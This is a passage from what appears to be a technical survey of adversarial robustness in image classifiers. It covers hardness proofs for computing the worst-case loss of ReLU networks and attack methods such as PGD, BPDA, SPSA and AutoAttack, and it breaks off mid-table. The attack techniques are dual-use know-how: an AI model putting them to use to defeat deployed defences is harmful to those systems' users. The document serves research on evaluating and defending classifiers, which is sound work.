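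A network with clean and certified accuracy both close to 100% on fresh images would prove that the distribution imposes no serious trade-off at that ε. The repeated failure to build one does not prove that such a trade-off exists, because the failure could have other causes. Networks trained for robustness do lose clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to training methods that generalise poorly, while Tsipras and colleagues suspect that it comes from the data. It could also come from too few examples, the choice of network, or the difficulty of computing a robust classifier even if one exists.

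## Proofs that the worst case is hard to compute

The models in the previous section assume that the highest loss around each input is known. Finding the adversarial risk of an actual network requires computing this loss. No known algorithm does so quickly for every ReLU network, and there are strong reasons to believe that none exists. The proofs concern a yes-or-no version of the inner maximisation, which is to decide, given a network, an input x, a radius ε and a threshold, whether some point in the perturbation set pushes the network's output above the threshold. A fast method for this problem would also find the maximum quickly, because each answer can halve the range in which the maximum may lie.

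### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theorists consider an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those in which every "no" answer has such a proof. For inputs of limited precision, such as pixel values, deciding whether a classifier makes an error somewhere in the perturbation set is in NP, because a misclassified point proves that the answer is "yes" and can be checked by running the network once. Deciding whether the classifier is correct throughout the set is in coNP, because the same point proves that the answer is "no".

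3SAT is the standard hard problem in NP. Its input is a list of clauses over variables that can be true or false. Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Trying all assignments takes 2^v steps for v variables.

A reduction from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation that preserves the answer. Every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT, so a fast algorithm for 3SAT would give a fast algorithm for all of NP. The same holds for any problem to which 3SAT reduces. Such a problem is NP-hard, and it is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that none exists, but this is unproven. Nearly all the results below depend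 on this assumption or a similar one.

### Exact maximisation by enumeration

The inner maximum of a ReLU network is hard to find only because there are so many regions of the input space to search. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the points with z = 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. The unit outputs 0 on one side of the boundary and z on the other. With n units and d inputs, these boundaries cut the input space into at most about n^d cells. Within a cell, no unit switches between 0 and z, so each output of the layer is a linear function of the input x plus a constant. The next layer's boundaries are therefore also flat within each cell, and they cut it into at most about n^d smaller pieces.

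For a network with ℓ layers, including the output layer, this gives at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and the network is linear on each. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this into an algorithm that lists the regions layer by layer and maximises the output on each by linear programming, a polynomial-time method for maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. An ℓ∞ perturbation set adds more inequalities. Under the 0-1 loss, the algorithm only needs to check whether some wrong class can score higher than the correct one, which linear programming can do because the difference between two scores is also linear on each region.

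The method is exact, and it is practical for tiny networks. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, there are at most 5,051 regions. With 100 or more inputs, the same layer can have a region for every combination of active and inactive units, or 2^100 (about 10^30) regions. A computer that handled a billion regions per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. A better algorithm might avoid visiting most regions, and the hardness proofs concern whether any algorithm could always do so.

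### A 3SAT formula written as a network

A compact reduction from 3SAT comes from Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a single-author technical report. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal has the value x if it is the variable itself and 1 − x if it is the negation. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

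- Three literal units, one per literal, each output max(0, v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value. They enter the network's output with weight 2/3.
- One overflow unit outputs max(0, L − 1/3), where L is the mean of the three literal values. It enters with weight −1.

The network's output is the sum over all clauses. If every input is 0 or 1, a clause contributes 1/3 when at least one of its literals is true and nothing otherwise:

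| True literals in the clause | From the literal units | From the overflow unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 |

So at the corners of the box, the output is one third of the number of satisfied clauses. But the inputs can also take values in between, and the reduction would fail if some fractional point had a higher output than every corner.

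To rule this out, let δ be the distance from an input to the nearer of 0 and 1, and D the sum of these distances over the three literals of a clause. A literal unit's contribution works out as (v − δ)/3, so the three together contribute L − D/3. The overflow unit then replaces L by 1/3 wherever L is larger, and the clause contributes

min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

Now round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. If the rounded assignment satisfies the clause, the clause contributes 1/3 after rounding and contributed at most 1/3 before. If the rounded assignment does not satisfy the clause, all three literals had values of at most 1/2, so each value was equal to its own δ. Then L = D/3, and the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding and contributes exactly 0 afterwards. Rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause, so a corner attains the maximum:

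highest output over the box = (m − u)/3,

where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. Soltanalian also compared this formula with exact numerical optimisation on 18 random 3SAT formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs, and the two agreed up to rounding error.

For example, three variables give eight clauses that contain all three, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of them false, so the highest output is 7/3. If we replace the clause with no negations by a second copy of one of the others, setting all variables to false satisfies every clause, and the highest output is 8/3. The box is also the ℓ∞ perturbation set with ε = 1/2 around its centre, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The eight clauses are therefore satisfiable exactly when the output can exceed 5/2 within ε = 1/2 of the centre. For m clauses, the threshold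 is (m − 1/2)/3.

Suppose that each of the two networks is used as a classifier that assigns label B when its output exceeds 5/2 and label A otherwise, and that the data distribution produces only the centre of the box, with label A. Both networks output −4/3 there, so both have an expected risk of 0 under the 0-1 loss. Under the same loss, the adversarial risk is 0 for the unsatisfiable formula and 1 for the satisfiable one. In the satisfiable case, all the misclassified points lie close to one corner and fill less than 1/24,000 of the box.

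A program can construct the network in time proportional to the formula's length, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the inner maximum, or for the adversarial risk, would make it possible to solve 3SAT in polynomial time. This is true even of an algorithm that works only for networks with a single hidden layer.

### Attacking, certifying and training

Katz and colleagues first claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Given linear conditions on the inputs and on the outputs, their problem is to decide whether some allowed input leads to an allowed output, which is slightly more general than the problem above. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, saw no reason to doubt the claim but found gaps in both halves of the proof.

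To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the short proof. But an input can be any real number, and they gave no argument that a suitable input with a short description always exists. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active. Given this list, the network is linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input or show that none exists for that list.

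The reduction from 3SAT failed at fractional inputs. It relied on a small sub-network that was meant to let through only inputs very close to 0 or 1, but this sub-network let through every value in between. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one whose output is 0 only at exactly 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues also repaired this half in an extended version.)

Sälzer and Lange then showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For deeper networks, it stays NP-hard if each ReLU has only one input with a non-zero weight, and also if all weights and constants come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). The networks in these proofs are not unusual in structure, although their weights encode a formula.

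Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove the result for adversarial examples themselves. Deciding whether any point within ε of a given input changes a ReLU classifier's answer is NP-complete in the ℓ∞ norm and the other ℓp norms, and so is deciding whether some such point produces a particular wrong answer. Certifying that no such point exists is therefore coNP-complete. If NP ≠ coNP, as most theorists believe, then some robust classifiers have no short proof of their robustness in any proof system, whereas an adversarial example is itself a short proof that an attack succeeds.

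Training for robustness adds a second search to this one. Marro and Lombardi ask whether a network of a given shape has permissible parameters that keep its answer constant across the perturbation set of one given input. They prove that this problem is complete for Σ2P, the class of problems of the form "is there an a such that, for every b, an easily checked condition holds?" Here a is a setting of the parameters and b is a perturbed input. Even a computer that solved every NP problem instantly would have to search for a, and theorists conjecture that Σ2P is strictly larger than NP.

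The problem in this theorem is hard because only some parameter settings are permissible. If all were allowed, setting every weight to zero would give a constant classifier, whose output no perturbation can change. The restriction can be any condition that a computer can check in polynomial time. In practice, the demand for high clean accuracy rules out the constant classifier, but the theorem makes no assumption about clean accuracy.

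Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many published defences. They point out that solvers for Σ2P-complete problems in logic do much worse in practice than solvers for 3SAT and related problems. The theorem is consistent with the record of broken defences but is weak evidence for this explanation, because a defence can also fail when its inventors tested it with a poor attack, whether or not robust parameters are hard to find.

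### Approximate answers

For many purposes, a bound within a known factor of the true value would be good enough. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) studied approximations to a closely related quantity, the smallest change to an input that alters the network's answer. They measured changes in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a lower bound on this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons and the o(1) term goes to zero as n grows. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of elements with as few of the available sets as possible. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem concerns what happens as n grows and sets no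 limit at any particular size.

Froese and colleagues show a stronger result for the highest output itself, which is NP-hard to approximate within any multiplicative factor. If the output layer of the 3SAT network subtracts (m − 1/2)/3, the highest output is 1/6 for a satisfiable formula and at most −1/6 for an unsatisfiable one. Even an estimate within a factor of a million of the true value has the correct sign, which is enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

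This argument depends on where zero lies, so we can conclude little from it about errors of a fixed size. Without the subtraction, the network's maximum is easy to approximate fairly well. If each clause contains three different variables, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8, so a random corner reaches at least 7/8 of the maximum on average. Doing better is NP-hard. Håstad proved in 2001 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment satisfies at most slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses. Under the same assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within several per cent of the maximum for large formulas.

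Another possible shortcut uses the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. Adding ε times this constant to the output at x gives an upper bound on the output anywhere in the perturbation set. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for every ℓp norm, even with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it within any factor is also NP-hard. An algorithm can still produce a valid upper bound quickly, but it cannot guarantee that the bound is close.

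### Few inputs, few layers and narrow layers

Enumeration takes polynomial time if the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are both fixed, but the exponent of N, the length of the network's description, depends on d. An algorithm that took, say, 2^d × N³ steps would be much better. With d = 10 and N = 1,000, it would take about 10^12 steps, whereas N^d is 10^30. An algorithm of this type would make networks with few inputs manageable, but whether one exists was an open problem until recently.

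Froese and colleagues prove that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm finds the maximum in time f(d) × N^o(d), whatever the function f. The hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, is that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. The exponent of N therefore almost certainly has to grow in proportion to d, as it does for enumeration.

Ordinary NP-hardness proofs use one input per variable, so they don't show that the problem is hard for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues start instead from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains a clique, a group of nodes all connected to one another, with one node of each colour. Their network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and each input selects a node by its number.

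The node numbers are whole numbers with no two pairs having the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. For each colour, the output contains a term that reaches 1 when that colour's input equals the number of one of its nodes and falls to 0 when the input is 1/8 away. For each pair of colours, it contains a term that reaches 1 when their two inputs add up to the sum for a connected pair of nodes and falls to 0 when the total is 1/4 away. With three colours there are six terms. If the graph has a clique with all three colours, the highest output is 6. If it has none, every choice of inputs makes at least one term 0, so the output never exceeds 5. An algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than d would find cliques fast enough to contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

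These results hold for any fixed number of hidden layers. If the depth is unlimited, maximising even a network with a single input is NP-hard. A layer of two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that each half covers the whole interval, and 50 such layers produce 2^50 linear pieces, about a quadrillion. Froese and colleagues prove that the exponent also has to grow in proportion to the number of layers. Having few inputs makes the problem easier only if the network is also shallow, and even tiny images have thousands of inputs.

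Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification remains NP-complete even for deep ReLU networks with only four units per layer. It takes polynomial time at width 1, and the case of width 2 is open. For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, a version of the problem that sets borderline cases aside is NP-complete at width 6.

Bournez and colleagues mostly study networks that receive their own output as their next input, as when a neural controller steers a machine step by step. They show that such a network of width 4 can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The network stores the contents of the Turing machine's tape in two numbers, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. The gap between these digits lets a continuous function read the leading digit, and multiplying by 4 brings up the next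 one.

A verifier, however, has to consider a solid box of starting points, almost none of which encode a tape. The fourth coordinate starts at 0, rises as soon as the network reads an invalid digit, and never falls, so a point that starts with an invalid encoding cannot count as a solution.

The difficulty of deciding whether such a network can reach a given region depends on the number of steps T it may take. If the verifier's running time may grow polynomially with T, the problem is NP-complete. If it may grow polynomially only with the number of digits in T, the problem is complete for NEXP, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, and provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm solves every case. A classifier that labels a single image makes one pass, so only the NP-completeness result applies to its adversarial risk.

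### Random noise on the weights

A reduction sets a network's weights very precisely, so the difficulty might vanish if the weights were slightly off. Something similar happens in linear programming. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for it, can take exponential time on specially built problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that adding a little random noise to the numbers makes its expected running time polynomial. This way of measuring difficulty, which averages the running time over small random changes to a worst-case problem, is called smoothed analysis.

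Soltanalian proves that exact verification remains hard even when small random noise affects every weight and constant in a network. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005, and the weights lie between −1 and 1. If an exact verifier ran in polynomial expected time on the noisy version of every such network, randomised algorithms could solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP.

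The plain reduction would fail under this noise, because the highest outputs in its two cases can differ by as little as 1/3 however many clauses there are, while the effect of the noise grows with the size of the network. Soltanalian therefore starts from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which at most 9/10 of the clauses can hold at once. For a formula with m clauses, the highest output is then either m/3 or at most 3m/10, and a threshold halfway between leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise shifts the output at any point by no more than a certain weighted sum of the individual errors, and the average of this sum is at most about 0.009m. The margin and the bound on this average both grow in proportion to m, so the margin remains larger, and the probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8).

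The proof in this part of the report is much longer than the proof of the clause identity, and Soltanalian acknowledges making substantial use of language models to explore proofs and draft the text. The conclusion is also narrow. It still allows an adversary to choose the network before the noise is added, and it covers only noise that is small compared with the weights. It does rule out the possibility that the hard networks are isolated points surrounded only by easy ones.

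### From constructed networks to trained ones

All these theorems are about the worst network, just as adversarial risk is about the worst perturbation. They show that, under the stated assumptions, no fast algorithm gives the right answer for every network, but they don't show that a network trained on photographs is hard to analyse. Marro and Lombardi say they chose the networks in their proofs without regard to how likely such networks are to arise. Soltanalian expresses similar reservations about trained networks, as do Bournez and colleagues.

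The 3SAT construction works for any ε, so a small ε does not by itself distinguish practical cases from constructed ones. The original network uses ε = 1/2, but multiplying the first-layer weights by 1/(2ε) and adjusting the constants adapts it to a perturbation set of any size. At ε = 8/255 the factor is about 16. If a network's weights are already fixed, however, a smaller ε can reduce the number of ReLUs that switch between active and inactive. Weng and colleagues sort ReLUs into those that stay active throughout the perturbation set, those that stay inactive, and those that can switch. Only the last group creates separate regions. If 20 units can switch, about a million linear programs are enough to find the worst case, even if the network has thousands of other units. In the 3SAT network every unit can switch. In a trained network the number depends on the weights, the input and ε, and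 no theorem described here predicts it.

The worst-case 0-1 loss can also be easy to compute even when the point with the highest loss is hard to find, as the first searches for adversarial examples showed. A single misclassified point determines it, and one is easy to find if there are many. The difficult cases are inputs whose adversarial examples are rare and inputs that have none, and both become more common as a network becomes more robust.

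Averaging over the data makes the problem easier still. If a fast method settles 99% of the test inputs, the adversarial error rate on the test set is known to within one percentage point, even if the remaining inputs are intractable. The single-point example shows that a distribution can put all its weight on a hard input, but nothing suggests that image distributions are constructed that way.

Few proofs cover typical cases. Marro and Lombardi observe that such proofs need assumptions about the training distribution and are very difficult to obtain even then. They cite two results that come closest. Degwekar and colleagues (2019) constructed classification tasks for which learning a classifier with 99% robust accuracy is as hard as learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard on average. Garg and colleagues (2020) required every input to carry a valid cryptographic signature,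 which stops attackers with limited computing power even though adversarial examples exist. Both results rely on cryptography built into the task, and photographs contain no signatures. The results therefore prove that average-case hardness is possible, but not that it occurs in image classification.

The theorems imply that, if P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time attack misses existing adversarial examples for some networks, and every polynomial-time verifier that never certifies a non-robust network also fails to certify some robust ones. How often these failures affect trained networks is an empirical question, and the running times of actual verifiers are more direct evidence on it than any of these proofs.

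### Networks whose worst case is easy

The worst case is easy to compute for some classes of models. For linear classifiers, the inner maximum has the simple formula given earlier. For monotone networks, in which raising an input never lowers the output, the highest output over an ℓ∞ box is at the corner where every input is as large as possible. Sälzer and Lange's result also implies that the problem is tractable for any ReLU network if the number of its ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

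Other restrictions make only one of the two extremes easy to find. In an input-convex network, the output is a convex function of the input, so linear programming can quickly find the lowest output over a box. Finding the highest can still be NP-hard. Soltanalian gives the example of a network that takes one input between 0 and 1 for each node of a graph and adds up |x_i − x_j| over all connected pairs of nodes, using two ReLUs per pair. Because the output is convex in each input, any input can be moved to one end of its range without lowering the output, so some corner of the box attains the maximum. At a corner, the output equals the number of connections between the nodes at 0 and the nodes at 1. Finding the maximum therefore means dividing the graph into two groups with as many connections between them as possible, which is an NP-hard problem called max-cut.

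The same example limits what algorithms can do for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, the simplest non-linear classifiers, which output the sign of a quadratic polynomial in the inputs. Marro and Lombardi credit Awasthi and colleagues (2019) with a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. For perturbations of limited Euclidean length, maximising a quadratic polynomial is a standard problem that can be solved quickly. Over an ℓ∞ box, however, max-cut becomes this problem when |x_i − x_j| is replaced by its square, which is also convex and has the same value at every corner. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for ℓ∞ perturbations must therefore leave a gap between the radius within which it can certify robustness and the radius within which it can find an adversarial example.

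## Attacks as estimates from below

No known algorithm quickly finds the highest loss in every perturbation set, so researchers usually rely on attacks, which give a lower bound on it. An attack's result does not show how far this bound is below the maximum. Since 2018, several teams have retested published defences (methods meant to make classifiers resist adversarial examples) with better attacks. They found that many defences that had looked robust had adversarial examples for almost every input.

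### Surrogate adversarial risk and obscurity

For an attack f that returns a point f(x, y) of the perturbation set N(x), Uesato and colleagues write the surrogate adversarial risk and the obscurity as follows, where L is the adversarial risk:

- Surrogate adversarial risk: L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(m(f(x, y)), y) ].
- Obscurity of the model to f: L − L̂(f).

Computing the obscurity to f requires knowing L, but a stronger attack g gives a lower bound of L̂(g) − L̂(f). Under the 0-1 loss, this bound is how many percentage points lower robust accuracy is under g than under f.

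A misclassified point proves that an attack has succeeded. When an attack fails, there may be no such point, or there may be many that the search missed, and the result is the same either way. A robust accuracy of 0% is therefore exact for the images tested, but one of 60% is only an upper bound.

An attack run with too little computation can make an undefended network look almost perfectly robust, as an example from Uesato and colleagues shows. Their network correctly classified 75% of unchanged photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. On 100 random test images with ε = 2/255, one attack left an accuracy of 72% when run with the least computation per step. With 32 times as much computation per step, the same attack left 10% and another attack left 0%.

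### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It uses the gradient of the loss, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Backpropagation, the method that also drives training, computes all these rates in one backward pass through the network. For an ℓ∞ perturbation set, PGD works as follows:

1. Start at a random point of the perturbation set.
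2. Compute the gradient of the loss, usually the cross-entropy, at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards otherwise.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation set: return any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value, or outside the valid range, to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, often between 20 and 100.
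6. Restart from other random points and keep the worst result for each image.

For the linear classifier with 100 equal weights, the gradient has the same signs everywhere, so steps of ε/4 reach the worst corner of the box from any starting point in at most eight moves, and PGD finds the worst case exactly. In a deep network, the signs change from place to place. PGD can then stop at a local maximum, where no small move raises the loss even though a more distant point has a higher loss. Random restarts make this less likely, but it can still happen.

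The step size also matters. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a PGD variant for 1,000 steps against adversarially trained networks, using seven step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the steps were extremely small, and the runs with extremely small steps did not end with better results. An evaluation with 1,000 steps may therefore be hardly stronger than one with a few dozen.

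### The loss that the attack maximises

Cross-entropy is a natural choice for an attack because networks train on it, but it can fail when the network's scores are far apart. The network computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts these scores into probabilities. If the correct class's logit is 10 above the runner-up's, the runner-up has a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying every logit by 20 leaves the network's answers unchanged but widens the gap to 200. The runner-up's probability is then about 10^−87, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. This makes the gradient of the cross-entropy exactly zero, so PGD stays at its starting point.

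Croce and Hein found this problem in a published defence by Atzmon and colleagues, whose network had a clean accuracy of 81.30% on CIFAR-10. An attack on the cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 79.67%, while an attack on a different loss reduced it to 41.16%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

The other failure would occur even with a perfect search. Suppose that a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at one point in a perturbation set and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 at another, with the correct class listed first. The network misclassifies only the second point, but the cross-entropy is higher at the first (0.92 against 0.80). An attack that maximized the cross-entropy exactly would therefore choose the first point over the second and miss the error.

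The margin loss avoids this. It is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit:

margin loss = z_y − max z_j, where the maximum runs over all classes j other than y.

The attack minimises the loss, which is negative exactly when the classifier gives a wrong answer. The minimum is therefore negative if the perturbation set contains an adversarial example. Uesato and colleagues used this loss because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input, which makes the search easier.

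The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by the difference between the highest and the third-highest logit. They reverse the sign so that the attack maximises the result, which they call the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For logits of 10, 7 and 4, with the first class correct, the DLR is −3/6 = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if all three logits are multiplied by 1,000.

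On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the average robust accuracy under the best single setting of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. The margin loss and DLR are about equally good on average, but on individual networks the margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes this unavoidable. They described three causes and found a way round each:

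| Cause | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients: an operation has no derivative, or a misleading one | Rounding pixel values | Run the real operation forwards, but use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients: the network makes random choices for each input | Resizing the image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
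| Vanishing or exploding gradients: the computation is very deep | Running an optimisation procedure on each image before classifying it | Express the input through other variables whose gradients behave well |

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the countermeasure for shattered gradients. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image is close to the original. When computing the gradient, BPDA can therefore treat the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but Athalye and colleagues found it good enough for an attack over many steps.

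Another approach does without gradients. Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), a method from 1992 that needs only the network's outputs. It chooses a random direction v whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 and computes the loss J a small distance δ away on either side of the current point:

estimate for coordinate i = v_i × [J(x + δv) − J(x − δv)] / (2δ).

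If J is roughly linear over that distance, the fraction equals the sum of g_j v_j over all coordinates j, where g is the gradient. Multiplying by v_i gives g_i plus a term g_j v_j v_i for each other coordinate j. These extra terms are equally likely to be positive or negative, so they average to zero. SPSA therefore averages the estimate over many random directions, takes a step and projects the result back into the perturbation set.

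The distance δ makes SPSA useful against shattered gradients. Rounding turns a smooth slope into a staircase, where the derivative is zero on every stair, but two points several stairs apart still differ in height. However, SPSA takes a lot of computation. With n directions and d coordinates, the typical error of the estimate is about √(d/n) times the length of the gradient. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 directions per step, which makes this factor about 0.6 for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 4 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. For the photograph, a single estimate is mostly noise, and progress depends on errors cancelling over successive steps.

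SPSA fails if the loss is flat over the distance δ, or if the misclassified region is so small that it can't be detected from the losses around it. It can also stop at a local optimum, as PGD can. If a network is slow to classify an image, attacking it with SPSA may take too long.

### Five defences measured again

Uesato and colleagues tested four defences that they suspected of obscurity and one, adversarial training, that they did not. For each, they first repeated the original kind of evaluation under common conditions and then ran an attack chosen for that defence:

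| Defence | Images and ε | Accuracy in the original kind of test | New attack | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, which shifts each image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | about 10% |
| JPEG compression before classification | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradient averaged over random draws | about 1% |
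| High-level guided denoiser, a network that cleans each image | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | PGD on denoiser and classifier together | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

The guided denoiser won a competition in which it withstood more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. Its inventors also tested it on adversarial examples made for the original classifier without the denoiser, and it removed their effect almost completely. But the denoiser is an ordinary network with usable gradients, so Uesato and colleagues could run PGD, an existing attack, on the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0%, so the model's obscurity to the original attack was at least 75 percentage points.

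They also tested a detector that flagged images with low probability under a model of natural images. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples. They then changed the attack's objective so that it searched for misclassified images that also had high probability under the model, and the detector caught none.

Most of these results are based on 1,000 test images. PixelDefend was so slow that the team could test it on only 100, so its 10% figure has a standard error of about 3 points, which is small compared with a drop of 65 points.

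The adversarially trained network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA, so the gradient-free attack was weaker overall. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of the images. This suggests that useless gradients were not causing PGD to miss many adversarial examples, although Uesato and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive. Both attacks search the same loss surface by local steps, so they can miss the same examples, and close agreement between them does not rule out a further drop in accuracy of a few points. Croce and Hein later attacked Mądry and colleagues' own network, which was also adversarially trained, and lowered its reported accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04%.

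### Re-evaluations of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined all the papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two that offered proofs. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. Using the norm and ε specified in each paper, they defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partially. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% previously obtained with SPSA.

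One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The string changes in jumps, so it has no useful derivative. Its inventors had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with ramps when computing gradients and reduced the accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding had kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. They attribute this to the weak attack the inventors used during training.

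Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy claimed in two papers, both of which used adversarial training. One was by Mądry and colleagues, and the other claimed an accuracy of only 16% at about half the usual ε.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that hardly any defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Almost all of these defences had withstood an adaptive attack by their own inventors, but Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of an undefended network.

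The attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than those the defences' inventors had used, usually plain gradient descent with a better loss. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Another was to choose a loss whose optimum need not be an adversarial example, so even a perfect search could fail. Several inventors had claimed that their defence strengthened adversarial training, but the combination was often weaker than adversarial training alone, as with thermometer encoding.

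Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences. One group did not reply, and the others accepted that the attacks worked. The team concluded that no single strategy would have defeated every defence and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

The pattern is not confined to image classifiers: a 2025 study broke twelve published defences for language models with stronger adaptive attacks.

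### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein set out to automate as much of the evaluation as they could. A poorly tuned attack gives a flattering robust accuracy, and the people who tune it are usually the inventors of the defence. Their ensemble, AutoAttack, has no settings for the user to adjust. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
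- APGD with a DLR loss that aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the highest loss within a fixed distance.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. With a budget of 100 iterations, it checks progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The search therefore covers a wide area first and a smaller one later, and users don't have to choose a step-size schedule.

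This automation makes a modest difference by itself. On the 43 networks, it lowered the average robust accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.9 points compared with the best fixed setting of PGD, depending on the loss. Combining different attacks matters more, because a network that resists one can be defenceless against another. Four CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and Hein's evaluation illustrate this, with all figures in per cent:

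| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Inventors' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues (without adversarial training) | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
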